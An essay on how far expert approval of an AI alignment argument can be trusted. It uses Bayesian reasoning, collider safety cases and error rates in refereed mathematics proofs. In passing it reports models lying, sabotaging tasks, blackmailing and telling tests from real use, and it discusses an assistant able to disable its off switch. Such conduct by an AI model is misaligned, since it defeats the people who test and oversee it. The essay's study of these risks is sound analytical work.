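# How much assurance expert sign-off gives for a proposed alignment argument

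## What experts approve when they sign off on an alignment argument

AI alignment research tries to make artificial intelligence systems act as their developers and users intend. Developers train modern AI models rather than writing their behaviour line by line. The model produces outputs, a scoring procedure rewards some of them, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers so that rewarded outputs become more likely. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes the two ways this usually goes wrong. The scoring procedure may reward something the developers did not want, such as answers that merely sound right to a hurried grader. Or the scoring may be fine, but the model learns a different aim that earned the same reward in training and leads to different behaviour in new situations. According to *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation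 for Beginners*, a primer from the Washington think tank CSIS, researchers have recorded advanced models lying, hiding abilities, sabotaging tasks and blackmailing people, though many of the most worrying cases come from staged experiments.

An *alignment argument* is a chain of premises and inferences meant to show that an AI system will act as its developers or users intend. *Expert sign-off* is a statement by qualified reviewers that they have examined an argument and accept it. Companies have started to build procedures around such statements. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, calls for structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. The journalist 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, reported that another team member would write a dissent looking for flaws, and senior leaders would then review the document,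 each with the power to stop the run.

### Three forms of alignment argument

The most exact form is a theorem about an idealised system. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proves one about the off-switch game, a one-round model of an AI assistant and a human. The assistant can disable the switch and act, wait for the human's decision, or shut itself off. Nayebi gives it five scores: for deferring to the human, keeping the switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding large side effects, and doing its task. The assistant maximises their sum, with weights α₁ to α₅ in falling order. Waiting rather than acting lifts the deference score from −1 to +1, a gain of 2α₁. Against that, the assistant can lose at most 2α₃ in truthfulness, α₄ in side effects and 2Bα₅ in task score, where B is the largest size the task score can reach. So if

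α₁ > α₃ + ½α₄ + Bα₅

waiting always wins, and the assistant always defers.

Anyone can check that inequality by hand, but its relevance to a real product depends on the assumptions. Trained models do not maximise a known sum exactly, so Nayebi proves a second version in which the chance of failure stays below a constant times the error in the learned scores and in the planning. Nayebi calls keeping that error small "the ordinary ML task of data coverage and generalization", but for a deployed model that task is a large part of the alignment problem.

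A definition can also contain an assumption. Nayebi counts the off switch as working in a given state if waiting and then receiving the human's "off" leads to an off state, but the definition of off states includes every state reached that way. The switch therefore counts as working in every state, even one in which the assistant has disabled it, and the score for keeping it usable can never fall. The proof is still valid, but the clause about preserving the switch no longer means what an engineer would take it to mean. In an earlier paper, *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2025), Nayebi concedes that the area has few proven guarantees and that theorists have mostly obtained them for particular toy scenarios.

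A *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), the British nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965, and makers of cars and medical systems later adopted it. *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (Long, 2026) explains that safety engineers first draw a boundary around the system, then list the conditions under which it will operate, and argue for safety only inside those limits.

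Buhl and colleagues sketched what a safety case for alignment might contain. Their imagined system is a research agent that learns through debate: two AI systems argue over an answer, a judge picks the winner, and training rewards the winner. The case rests on four claims:

- Training has brought both debaters close to their best possible play.
- Debaters who play that well give correct answers nearly all the time.
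- Continued training keeps the error rate low during deployment.
- The agent works in a setting where a few errors cannot do unacceptable harm.

The support for these claims is very mixed. For the claim that good enough debaters exist and can run on realistic computing power, Buhl and colleagues want a mathematical proof. For the claim that training has settled down, they would check whether further training still brings gains. They call the claim that training would miss its target mainly because a model avoids trying certain strategies "mostly a hunch", and they leave its evidence box blank. They do not think anyone could yet make a strong alignment argument from the sketch, but an expert who signed off on a finished version would be approving proofs, measurements and hunches together.

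The loosest form is an informal chain of reasoning backed by experiments. Researchers might place a model in a "honeypot", a realistic scene in which an aligned and a misaligned model would act differently, and use its behavior there to predict how it will act elsewhere. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) lists this among possible future arguments and adds that there are not yet reliable methods for measuring how misaligned a model is. Feakins and colleagues object to relying on such tests when they come only at the end of development. They argue that aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout development, and that a good test flight is one item in a much longer case. They fault much of the work on AI safety cases for concluding that a system is safe because its developer found nothing wrong with it at deployment.

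### One argument in four steps

Suppose a company wants to release an assistant for office work and offers this argument:

1. Training rewarded honest answers.
2. The assistant answered honestly in tests.
3. The tests resemble deployment.
4. So the deployed assistant will be honest.

| Step | What a reviewer can check | What stays open after a careful reading |
|---|---|---|
| Training rewarded honesty | The scoring rules and a sample of scored answers | Whether graders rewarded honesty or only the look of it |
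| Tests showed honesty | The questions, the scoring and the statistics; the reviewer can run the tests again | Dishonesty on matters where the testers do not know the truth either |
| Tests resemble deployment | Topics, length, tools and users, against records of real use | Whether the assistant behaves alike in both |
| The deployed assistant will be honest | Whether this follows from the three premises | Nothing, if the premises hold and the wording is exact |

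Even the test results, which look the most solid, leave room for a lie rate of 0.3%. Suppose the company asked 1,000 questions and found no dishonest answer. An assistant that lied on 0.3% of such questions would still pass all 1,000 about one time in twenty, because 0.997 to the power of 1,000 is about 0.05. At a million answers a day, that rate would mean 3,000 lies. The evidence therefore doesn't show that the assistant will be honest. It might show that the assistant will be honest except in a few cases per thousand, but then somebody has to argue that those cases are acceptable, which Buhl and colleagues treat as a separate claim in their sketch.

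The claim about rewards is vulnerable to systematic mistakes by graders. Random mistakes average out over a long training run, as Buhl and colleagues note, but more data will not correct systematic ones. If graders regularly prefer a confident falsehood to an awkward truth, training will teach the model to give the falsehood.

Most of the trouble lies in the claim that tests resemble deployment, which was once a reasonable default but now needs its own evidence. A reviewer can compare test questions with real ones and find them alike in every respect a person would think of, but the claim depends on whether the model responds to some difference between them. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, found that it had become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real use, and that dangerous abilities could therefore go unnoticed before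 release. Five months later, Casper and Mindermann (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, listed this awareness of being tested among the tendencies that now hinder safety testing in practice.

### What "approved" can mean

A reviewer who approves the office assistant's argument could mean that the inferences are valid, so the conclusion is true if the premises are. The reviewer could also mean that the premises are true of the real system, a judgment that requires access to the system or trust in whoever measured it. Or the reviewer could believe the conclusion, perhaps for reasons that appear nowhere in the document. Logicians call an argument sound when its inferences are valid and its premises are true. A sound argument always has a true conclusion, but an unsound argument can have one too. *The Existential Risk of Math Errors*, an essay on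 gwern.net, recounts that Isaac Newton gave two proofs of the same solution to a probability problem and only one of them worked, so readers who accepted the bad proof were still right about the answer.

The same essay quotes the mathematician Richard Hamming on a very narrow check. Before the first atomic bomb test, a colleague asked Hamming to check a calculation of the probability that the bomb would ignite the whole atmosphere. Hamming reported that the arithmetic seemed correct but that nobody had measured the relevant properties of oxygen and nitrogen at such high energies. The colleague replied that he had wanted a check of the arithmetic, not the physics. Someone who heard only that a mathematician had checked the calculation could easily have assumed that he had approved the physics too.

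*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) identifies three places where a scientific risk argument can fail: its calculations, its model of the particular situation, and the background theory behind that model. In the office example, the arithmetic on the 1,000 answers is the calculation, the test set is the model of deployment, and the belief that rewarding honesty produces honesty is the theory. Ord and colleagues ask that models and theories be "adequate" rather than correct, meaning accurate enough for the question at hand. Newtonian mechanics, for example, is false but adequate for most engineering, though useless for the orbits of electrons. Tests likewise need not copy deployment in every detail, as long as they match it in whatever affects honesty, but nobody has a full list of those factors.

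A *serious flaw* is an error or gap that leaves the conclusion unproved as written, whether or not the conclusion is true. The company's argument would have a serious flaw if the 1,000 test questions and their answers had also appeared in the training data, because the assistant could have done well from memory, though it might still be honest. An argument has a *false conclusion* when its claim is wrong, for example if the released assistant tells users that it has checked their figures when it has not. A *premise gap* is a mismatch between what an argument assumes about a system and how the real system behaves. If the assistant answers truthfully when a question looks like a test and less carefully otherwise, the argument fails even if every inference is valid and every reported number is accurate. It makes sense to count premise gaps separately from reasoning errors because careful reading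 can expose a bad inference, whereas a premise gap may be found only when someone measures the system.

The *base rate of flaws* is the share of arguments of a given kind that contain a serious flaw before the review in question, and the *detection rate* is the probability that a review finds a serious flaw that is present. Together they determine the *residual flaw probability*, which is the probability that an approved argument has a serious flaw. A *shared blind spot* is a class of flaws that all reviewers in a group tend to miss for the same reason. For example, five statisticians who have never worked with models that recognise tests might all approve the office assistant's test results, and the fifth approval would add very little assurance beyond the first.

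### Why the measurements come from mathematics

Nobody can yet estimate these quantities from the record of alignment arguments. Buhl and colleagues described their 2025 sketch as the first detailed one for an alignment safety case, so there is no long list of approved arguments known to have held up or failed. Mathematics has such a list, and its arguments are the easiest to check of any that people write, because the premises are definitions and earlier theorems and a competent reader can test each step without a laboratory. When someone finds an error, mathematicians can usually agree that it is one, and the correction is dated. The seventeenth-century scholar Marin Mersenne believed that 2⁶⁷ − 1 was prime. In 1903 Frank Cole showed that it equals 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287, which anyone can confirm by multiplying. Even for mathematics, though, *The Existential Risk of Math Errors*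 describes most discussion of how often published proofs fail, including its own, as anecdotal.

Mathematicians check one another's work mainly through refereeing. A journal editor sends a submitted paper to one or more specialists, who read it and advise the editor to publish it, return it for changes or reject it. These referees are usually unpaid and anonymous to the author, and they largely decide for themselves how much of the proof to check line by line.

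A *proof assistant*, such as Lean or Isabelle, is a program that checks each logical step of a proof written in a formal language. Someone must first translate the ordinary mathematical text into that language, a step called *formalisation*. The program can confirm that the formal statement is proved, but people still have to judge its *faithfulness*, meaning whether it expresses the intended informal claim. Nayebi's off switch, which works by definition, is the sort of thing that would pass the program's check but that people would judge unfaithful.

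Using mathematics as a comparison could mislead in either direction. Proofs have precise definitions and no premises about how a trained machine behaves, so their flaw rates may be far too low for an argument like the office assistant's. Mathematicians also seem to have a good sense of which theorems are true, so many faulty proofs turn out to have correct results, and no one has shown that alignment researchers have the same sense for AI systems. Other differences favour safety cases. A referee is often a busy volunteer with no duty to look for disaster, whereas a company could pay a hostile team to spend months on one safety case and run experiments on the system itself. A safety case can also offer several independent lines of support, so it may survive a bad step that would invalidate a proof. How these differences balance depends largely on how often alignment arguments fail through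 bad reasoning and how often through premise gaps, and no one has figures for that split.

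## How to turn an approval into a probability

Approval is evidence that an argument is sound only to the extent that reviewers approve sound arguments more often than flawed ones. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 similar arguments contain a serious flaw, and that reviewers reject half of the flawed arguments and approve all the sound ones. They reject 100 arguments and approve 900, of which 100 are flawed. Someone who knows only that the reviewers approved an argument should therefore put the chance of a serious flaw at 100 in 900, or about 11%, down from 20% before the review.

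The general formula needs the base rate of flaws (e), the detection rate (d) and a false-rejection rate (f), which is the share of sound arguments that reviewers turn down. Flawed arguments that win approval make up e(1 − d) of the total, and sound ones that win approval make up (1 − e)(1 − f). So

residual flaw probability = e(1 − d) / [e(1 − d) + (1 − e)(1 − f)]

This calculation applies Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a probability given new evidence. The rule is easier to use with odds. Before the review, the odds that an argument is sound are (1 − e) to e, and approval multiplies them by (1 − f)/(1 − d). In the example, approval doubles the odds from 4:1 to 8:1, which gives the same 11% chance that the argument is flawed.

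### Approval from reviewers who rarely object

If a reviewer catches only 5% of flaws, their approval multiplies the odds that the argument is sound by 1/0.95, or about 1.05. The chance of a flaw falls from 20% to 19%, so the approval adds almost no assurance. Rejecting more arguments does not by itself make a reviewer's approval more informative. If a reviewer rejects half of all arguments at random, d and f are both 50% and the multiplier is exactly 1.

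Readers seldom know a panel's detection rate, but they may know how often it rejects arguments, which limits how much assurance its approval can give. If 20% of arguments are flawed and the panel rejects 2% of all arguments, it catches at most a tenth of the flawed ones, even if it never rejects a sound one. At least 18% of the arguments it approves are then flawed. This limit does not apply when authors fix the flaws reviewers find and the panel then approves the new version. For a safety case that goes through several drafts, the number of serious objections reviewers raised is more useful than the number of final rejections, which may be rare because the flaws were fixed.

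High assurance requires very good reviewers. With the same 20% base rate and no false rejections, reviewers would have to catch 96% of flawed arguments for an approved argument to have a 1% chance of being flawed, and 99.6% for a 0.1% chance. Records of refereed proofs give some idea of e in mathematics, and experiments on referees give some idea of d.

### From a flawed argument to a disaster

A flaw in an argument for safety does not by itself hurt anyone. To connect the two, Ord and colleagues use a formula in their paper on improbable risks, which the *Journal of Risk Research* published in 2010. Let X be the disaster and A the statement that the argument against it is sound. Then

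P(X) = P(X|A) · P(A) + P(X|not A) · P(not A)

where P(X|A) means the probability of X if A is true. An expert report that puts the risk at one in a billion has estimated only P(X|A). Suppose the chance that the report's argument is flawed is one in a thousand, and the chance of disaster if it is flawed is also one in a thousand. The second product alone is then one in a million, so the overall risk is a thousand times the figure in the report. A report that calls the disaster impossible has the same problem, because it has shown only that P(X|A) is zero.

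An approval enters the formula through P(not A), which for an approved argument is the residual flaw probability. The example in the table is an argument with a risk estimate of one in a million, from a class in which one argument in a thousand fails.

| Chance of disaster if the argument is flawed | Overall chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | about 1 in 2,000 |
| 1 in 10 | about 1 in 10,000 |
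| 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 500,000 |
| 1 in a million | 1 in a million |

The one-in-a-million figure is right only in the last row, where the disaster would be just as unlikely without the argument. In the top two rows, the calculated figure barely affects the answer, so lowering it to one in a billion through a more careful calculation would not help.

When the calculated risk is close to zero, doubt about the argument pushes the estimate up, because almost any other value is higher. Ord and colleagues accept that for middling probabilities, extra uncertainty could as easily lower a risk as raise it. If the calculated risk is 10%, a small chance of a flaw might move it to 10.001%, a change too small to matter. *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*, an online essay, describes a creationist who calculated odds of 10 to the power of 4,478,296 to one that God had made the living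 cell. The figure depended on the assumption that the only alternative was assembly by pure chance, and more careful arithmetic could not have fixed that.

### How Ord and colleagues estimated failure rates

To estimate P(A), Ord and colleagues multiply the chances that the argument's theory (T), model (M) and calculations (C) hold up:

P(A) = P(T) · P(M|T) · P(C)

"Probing the Improbable" breaks the probability that an argument is sound into the probabilities that its theory, model and calculations are correct. It treats the calculations as independent of the other two, since a sum can be right even in a bad model. There are well-known failures of each kind. Lord Kelvin's theory was wrong when he put the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years, because nobody then knew that radioactive decay heats the planet. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo bomb test understood the nuclear physics,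 but their model left out a reaction of lithium-7, so they expected 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 through a calculation error, because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones.

Ord and colleagues use the rate at which journals retract, or formally withdraw, published papers as a lower bound on the rate of serious flaws, because many flawed papers are never retracted. Cokol and colleagues found in 2007 that journals had retracted about 6.3 of every 100,000 papers in MEDLINE, a large biomedical database. They also estimated that the rate would be between one in a thousand and one in a hundred if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones.

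The raw retraction rate has since risen about tenfold. According to *Characteristics of retracted research papers before and during the COVID-19 pandemic*, journals had retracted 14,717 of the 24.5 million papers PubMed listed for 1999 to 2022, or 6 in 10,000. Many of those retractions may be for fraud, which is little guide to how often honest experts make mistakes. Ord and colleagues cite a finding that honest error caused 62% of retractions between 1982 and 2002. But *Characteristics of retracted biomedical research papers from Latin American institutions* attributes only 21.5% of a sample of 181 retractions to error and 63% to misconduct. If the 21.5% share held everywhere, which nobody has shown, about 1.3 in 10,000 papers would be retracted for error.

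Ord and colleagues used hospital records to estimate how often people make calculation errors. Hospital staff make mistakes in about 5% of drug administrations and give the wrong dose in roughly 1 to 2%, even though lives depend on it. Ord and colleagues assumed that risk analysts are better at arithmetic, but not by many orders of magnitude, and settled on one mistake per thousand simple calculations. They also cite a check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* that found errors in about 11% of statistical results. Most were rounding or copying errors, so the 11% doesn't show how often an error undermines a paper's conclusion.

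None of these sources measures the inputs to the formula. A retraction rate for medical papers and an error rate for drug charts make it hard to believe that only one in a million complicated arguments fails, but they can't be used to tell whether the failure rate is one in a hundred or one in ten thousand.

### The Large Hadron Collider

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, built the Large Hadron Collider to smash protons together at higher energies than any earlier machine. Critics feared that a collision might create a small black hole that would grow and consume the Earth, and some sued to stop the start-up in 2008.

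The legal scholar Johnson (2009) recounts in *The Black Hole Case* that the physicists' reasons for confidence had already changed twice by then. In 1999 physicists assured people that no accelerator in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. Two years later, theorists showed that the new collider could make one if space has extra dimensions. In 2003 a CERN group answered that any such black hole would evaporate at once through Hawking radiation. Nobody had observed Hawking radiation, and in 2004 a pioneer of the theory cast doubt on it.

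The physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano then wrote a new, layered analysis, which Ord and colleagues admire. Black holes should evaporate under several theories. If they did not, they should also be unable to shed their electric charge, and the cosmic rays that strike planets and stars at enormous energies would already have exposed the danger. If that argument also failed, the black holes would either take longer to consume the Earth than the planet will last, or would also form inside dense stars and destroy them, yet astronomers observe such stars lasting far longer than that would allow. Each layer matters only if the earlier ones fail, so an error in one need not invalidate the whole case.

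Experts then approved the analysis in increasingly strong terms. Giddings and Mangano had found "no risk of any significance whatsoever". *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (Johnson, 2017) reports that CERN's safety group restated this as "no conceivable danger", and a CERN policy committee then called the group's report "proof". All five members of the safety group came from CERN's own theory division. John Ellis, a CERN theorist who worked on a safety report, later called such reviews a "foregone conclusion" because the cosmic-ray evidence always settled the matter. He may well have been right about the physics, but if reviewers would have approved the analysis whether or not it was sound, their approval leaves the odds unchanged, and an outsider has to rely on the argument itself.

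Ord and colleagues asked how small the chance of disaster would have to be for the experiment to be acceptable, without calculating the chance itself. The end of the world would have killed at least 6.5 billion people, the population at the time. If society would accept 1,000 expected deaths for the sake of the experiment, the product P(X|not A) · P(not A) must stay below 1,000 divided by 6.5 billion, or about 1.5 in 10 million. If only one argument in 10,000 of this quality has a serious error, the chance of disaster given an error must be below 0.15%. They thought it too bold to assume that without a substantial argument, and concluded that the safety report should not end the assessment of the experiment's safety.

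Ord and colleagues present the 1,000 deaths and the one in 10,000 as illustrations. Ord later gave a personal estimate of between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million, published in a correction to Ronald Bailey's *Reason* article *A 1-in-1,000 Chance of Gotterdammerung*. At the other extreme, Mangano cited a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk. Johnson explains in a footnote that this was the chance that one particular white dwarf would have survived if the laws of physics allowed dangerous black holes. The figure is very strong evidence against such black holes if the astrophysics is right, but it does not measure the chance that the astrophysics is wrong.

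Experts had already missed a flaw in the safety case for an earlier machine, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider on Long Island. People feared that it might create "strangelets", clumps of exotic matter that could convert the whole planet. An influential 1999 analysis used cosmic rays to put the risk below 2 in a billion per year. It took about 30 steps, and Ord and colleagues point out that a one-in-10,000 chance of error in each would give about a 0.3% chance of error overall. In 2005, after the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in this kind of reasoning. The Earth's survival is weak evidence of safety, because nobody would be around to observe its destruction. Their corrected upper limit on the risk was even lower, below one in a trillion per year, so the flaw gave no reason to think the machine dangerous.

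### Does a flaw make the disaster likely?

Critics of the formula would expect that outcome. In the comments on *Evaluating Risks of Low-Probability High-Cost Events* (2009), a post on the blog Schneier on Security, Randall wrote that a flaw in the safety argument would mean only that nobody had proved the collider safe. If one paper in 10,000 is wrong, someone who publishes a paper arguing that a pink unicorn will not impale them does not therefore face a one-in-10,000 risk of impalement. Another commenter invented "pencilets", which turn the universe into pencils if someone drops a pencil fast enough. If physicists have a one-in-10,000 chance of being wrong about this, and there is a 10% chance that pencilets exist if they are, then by the formula nobody should ever drop a pencil.

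When Ord presented the reasoning at an Oxford conference in 2008, Mangano similarly objected that the one-in-a-thousand chance could apply to everything. Ord replied that the analysis was only for experiments that threaten humanity's survival, but he could not name a second example when Bailey asked for one. The paper's better answer is that nobody knows of any way for a falling pencil to destroy the world, so not dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the two risks cancel. In the formula, P(X|not A) for pencils is practically zero, so the 10% in the pencilet story is absurd.

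So the dispute is about P(X|not A), the probability of disaster if the argument is flawed. A commenter on the essay *Advancing Certainty* proposes returning to what one had reason to believe before the argument. A person who miscalculates the odds of a lottery should still expect to lose, because nearly all tickets do. This seems right, but it makes the answer depend on the subject. Another reader of Schneier's blog noted that a flaw is harmless only if the other reasonable theories also make the disaster very unlikely. Ćirković (2012), in *Small Theories and Large Risks*, considers the opposite case, improbable theories that predict catastrophe with high probability. If 1% of the ways a safety argument could fail led to such a theory, P(X|not A) would be at least about 1%.

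Most of the remaining evidence about the collider was reassuring. Bailey rejected Ord's conclusion because such collisions have occurred in nature for billions of years without visible harm. This evidence is not conclusive, because the products of a cosmic-ray collision fly off at great speed while those of a collider can be almost at rest, which is why Giddings and Mangano had to turn to dense stars. Still, it is a second line of evidence that many errors in the theory of black holes would not undermine, so 0.15% looks less bold than Ord and colleagues made it sound.

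### Which arguments belong in the comparison?

The other disputed number is P(not A). *Advancing Certainty* objects to estimating it from old scientific blunders, because scientists have learned from them, and because a claim that a model might be wrong needs reasons like any other claim. It is partly a response to *Infinite Certainty*, which proposes that anyone who is 99.9999% sure should be able to make a million equally difficult statements and be wrong about once. In a reply, *I've got to admit I disagree with a lot of Advancing Certainty*, a reader expects more of today's physical theories to turn out wrong, and suggests comparing the two sides' records on a long list of test questions. That would produce data, but not about one-in-a-million claims, which would need millions of questions.

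Commenters on Schneier's blog also complained that the paper left out how much extra scrutiny the collider arguments had received. Johnson concedes that the retraction rate may be a poor comparison for that reason, but rejects the retort "If I've made a mistake, then point it out to me". Johnson thinks it is fair among scientists, but that a court has to allow for errors nobody has found yet. Heavy checking can also miss simple errors. One of the collider's magnets blew apart during a test in 2007, and the director of the American laboratory that built it admitted that designers and four engineering reviews had all missed "some very simple balance of forces".

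Johnson's remedy is to look for features that make error more likely: a new theory, a long chain of reasoning, rapid changes in the field, reviewers with careers at stake. This doesn't give a probability, but it does show whether to raise or lower one. Arguments that a trained AI system is aligned have most of these features.

The philosopher of science Crease (2016), in *Unknown unknowns*, would reject such estimates. He accepts probabilities based on records of real events, such as coin tosses and deaths, but thinks it foolish to act on probabilities derived from untested assumptions. That standard would also rule out the official collider estimates, since nobody has a record of worlds with and without dangerous black holes. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a paper on AI risk, answers a related objection: risk managers often have to work with imprecise and contested expert judgments, because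 doing nothing is also a choice. Ord and colleagues admit that their own argument could be wrong, but even someone who gave it only a 10% chance of being right would have to raise a one-in-a-billion estimate to about one in 10 million.

### What changes for an alignment argument

*Big Bang, Low Bar* also observes that the worry about tiny probabilities hardly arises for AI, because the probabilities of disaster people claim for it are far from tiny. This directly affects P(X|not A). If physicists' argument about black holes failed, they could still cite the survival of stars as evidence of safety. A company whose argument for an AI model failed would have a system whose aims nobody can inspect directly, in a field where researchers have already caught models lying and sabotaging tasks in tests.

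Suppose the company puts the chance of serious harm from its office assistant at one in a million. With the 11% residual flaw probability from the toy case and a 10% chance of serious harm if the argument is flawed, the chance is actually about 1.1%. To get down to one in a million without changing the 10%, the residual flaw probability would have to be about one in 100,000 or less. If a fifth of such arguments start out flawed, the reviewers could miss no more than about 4 of every 100,000 flawed arguments. Lowering the 10% would probably be easier, for example by denying the assistant access to anything it could seriously damage, provided those limits still hold when the argument about its honesty fails.

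## How many refereed proofs are wrong, and how often the theorem is false too

At least one expert should already have approved every proof in a mathematics journal, so the share that turn out to be flawed directly measures how likely a proof is to be flawed after an expert has approved it. Finding that share requires rereading a batch of published papers more carefully than the referees did and recording every error, which hardly anyone has done.

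### What careful rereading found

The best-known count comes from the computer scientist Leslie Lamport, who used reviews by George Bergman, an algebraist at Berkeley. Bergman wrote them for *Mathematical Reviews*, which assesses mathematical papers after publication. Lamport describes him in *Some Data on the Frequency of Errors in Mathematics Papers* (2022) as one of the few reviewers who read the papers carefully. In the early 1990s, Lamport went through Bergman's first 51 reviews and judged that 17 reported an error. About 25 years later he classified them again, along with 33 that Bergman had written since.

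| Bergman's reviews | Papers | With an error | With an incorrect result | Incorrect results as a share of flawed papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First batch | 51 | 17 (33%) | 8 (16%) | 47% |
| Later batch | 33 | 11 (33%) | 3 (9%) | 27% |
| All | 84 | 28 (33%) | 11 (13%) | 39% |

Lamport counted a false statement in a proof or result as an error if the author had believed it, which rules out typos. He also left out mistakes that were easy to correct. His definition of an error is close to that of a serious flaw, but a proof that skips a hard step without asserting anything false has a serious flaw and might have no error in Lamport's sense.

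The sample has weaknesses, most of which Lamport lists. The papers were all in Bergman's specialty, mainly ring theory, and were not chosen at random. Deciding what an author believed is subjective. Lamport was reassured that he got the same total when he counted the first batch twice, but he could not decide about one of those reviews and counted it as error-free to make the totals match. Even if the 84 papers were a random sample, the margin of error would run from about 24% to 44%. If Bergman missed some flawed papers, the true rate in this sample is higher. For example, if he caught four-fifths of them, about 42% of the papers were flawed.

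In *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, Castillo-Ramirez (2026) describes using AI to check "a few dozen" published papers in areas that interested him. The AI flagged a mistake in five, and he confirmed all five by hand. One was in his own 2023 paper, whose last section he had long doubted. The proof of a theorem described certain transformations wrongly, though the theorem still seems to hold. A former student had already pointed out the same problem to him.

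If "a few dozen" means 30 to 60 papers, Castillo-Ramirez found mistakes in 8 to 17% of them. That is well below Bergman's figure of a third, but Castillo-Ramirez doesn't know how many mistakes the AI missed. Both figures could be right if the AI caught fewer than half of the mistakes. All five of its flags were correct, but this doesn't show that such flags are nearly always correct, because it would happen one time in twenty even if only 55% of them were.

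Larger AI surveys are weak evidence of the error rate without that kind of checking by hand. *From Euler to Today* (Rivin, 2025) gives rates from 3.6% to 13.6% by field, but puts the rate for category theory at 6.1% in one place and 0% in another. The AI's own mathematics was also wrong for four of the seven Leonhard Euler papers that Rivin lists as flawed. Google DeepMind's Formal Papers project flagged 1,109 papers, but according to 新智元's *倒反天罡！谷歌AI狂查28000篇人类论文，重验2300年人类数学史* (2026), the project warns that a flag does not mean the paper is wrong.

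Bergman's figure of one third therefore remains the most useful single number, though the true rate could be much higher or lower. It estimates the probability that a flaw remains after ordinary refereeing, in one field and mostly before 2000. The rate for manuscripts before review was presumably higher.

### Why corrections and retractions show so little of this

Formal corrections are much easier to count than errors. In a 2013 article in the *Notices of the American Mathematical Society*, Joseph Grcar measured the share of papers for which journals had published a correction. Lamport points out that Grcar himself said few errors are reported that way. *Errors in mathematics literature*, a 2013 blog post by gaddeswarup, quotes Grcar's conclusion that mathematics has low correction rates but mathematicians probably make mistakes as often as other researchers do. Grcar suspected that a culture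 of perfection discourages people from discussing mistakes. The blogger adds that he and a coauthor were still finding mistakes in a paper they had published ten years earlier and had not finished the list of corrections.

As a rough comparison from medicine, *Errata in medical publications* (Hauptman, Armbrecht and colleagues, 2014) reports 4.2 correction notices per 100 articles. Bergman found serious errors at about eight times that rate.

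Retractions are rarer still, and their rate varies widely by publisher. Oppenlaender (2026), in *How Ten Publishers Retract Research*, found 3.97 retractions per 10,000 publications at Elsevier and 320 at Hindawi, across all fields. Misconduct and publishers' policies must explain much of this eightyfold gap, along with differences in how often authors make mistakes. The Association for Computing Machinery, which publishes many papers containing proofs, made its first retraction in 2020, though its catalogue goes back to at least 1997. One incident accounts for 98.3% of its 354 retractions. Bergman's rate of incorrect results, about 1,300 per 10,000, is more than 300 times Elsevier's retraction rate.

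An error shows up in such figures only if someone notices and reports it, and the author and journal then agree to publish a correction. Castillo-Ramirez writes that many mistakes known to experts are never written down. In *Reliable Research Literature*, a 2007 letter to the *Notices*, Cain accused some good journals of ignoring serious errors that readers reported, and of obstructing corrections. In *Conduct and Correctness in Mathematical Publishing*, Stoimenow (2012) describes trying to correct a main result of a monograph on which other published work depended. He objects to the excuse that a correction would interest too few readers, arguing that by the same standard nobody should publish proofs. Both wrote as aggrieved parties, so their accounts can't show how common such behaviour is.

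Corrections can lag far behind errors even when many people are looking. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an AI model. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) reports that three were withdrawn within days and fourteen were revised, about 2% in all. An AI checking system described in the same paper then found mistakes in all 11 manuscripts it examined, though the main conclusions survived revision. The manuscripts had not been refereed, and the mistakes may not all have been serious.

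So a low retraction or correction rate is no evidence that reviewers catch most flaws. The same would be true of a registry of AI safety cases from which companies had withdrawn very few. Before being reassured by the low number of withdrawals, a reader would want to know who had looked for errors and how much admitting one would have harmed the company.

### When the proof fails, is the theorem false?

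For about ten years, Lamport told audiences that about a third of published, refereed papers contain incorrect theorems. He retracted this in *Errors in Proofs* (Lamport 2019), writing that he should have said incorrect proofs or theorems. The difference was large in Bergman's 84 papers, of which 28 (33%) had an error but only 11 (13%) had an incorrect result.

*The Existential Risk of Math Errors* argues that false theorems are much more dangerous than bad proofs of true theorems, because people then act on something untrue while believing they have proved it, but it finds far more examples of bad proofs. It repeats a remark that Richard Hamming attributed to Ralph Boas, a former editor of *Mathematical Reviews*, that most of the new results were true but perhaps half of the proofs were wrong. A reader's comment on Shape of Code's *What is the error rate for published mathematical proofs*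 (2013) cites an unnamed past editor of *Mathematical Reviews* as saying that about half of published proofs are flawed. This may well be the same remark, so it should not count as a second source.

In Bergman's reviews, at least 11 of the 28 flawed papers (39%) had a false result, which is less comforting than the folklore. The true share could be higher, because a review that reports a broken proof does not establish that the theorem is true. Bergman may only have found no counterexample. The sample is also small, and the margin of error runs from about 24% to 58%.

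False results also spread to later papers. Two of the eight in the first batch were false because they relied on results from two other papers that Bergman had found to be incorrect. The reasoning in the later papers may have been otherwise sound, and a referee who trusted the published literature would have had no reason to object.

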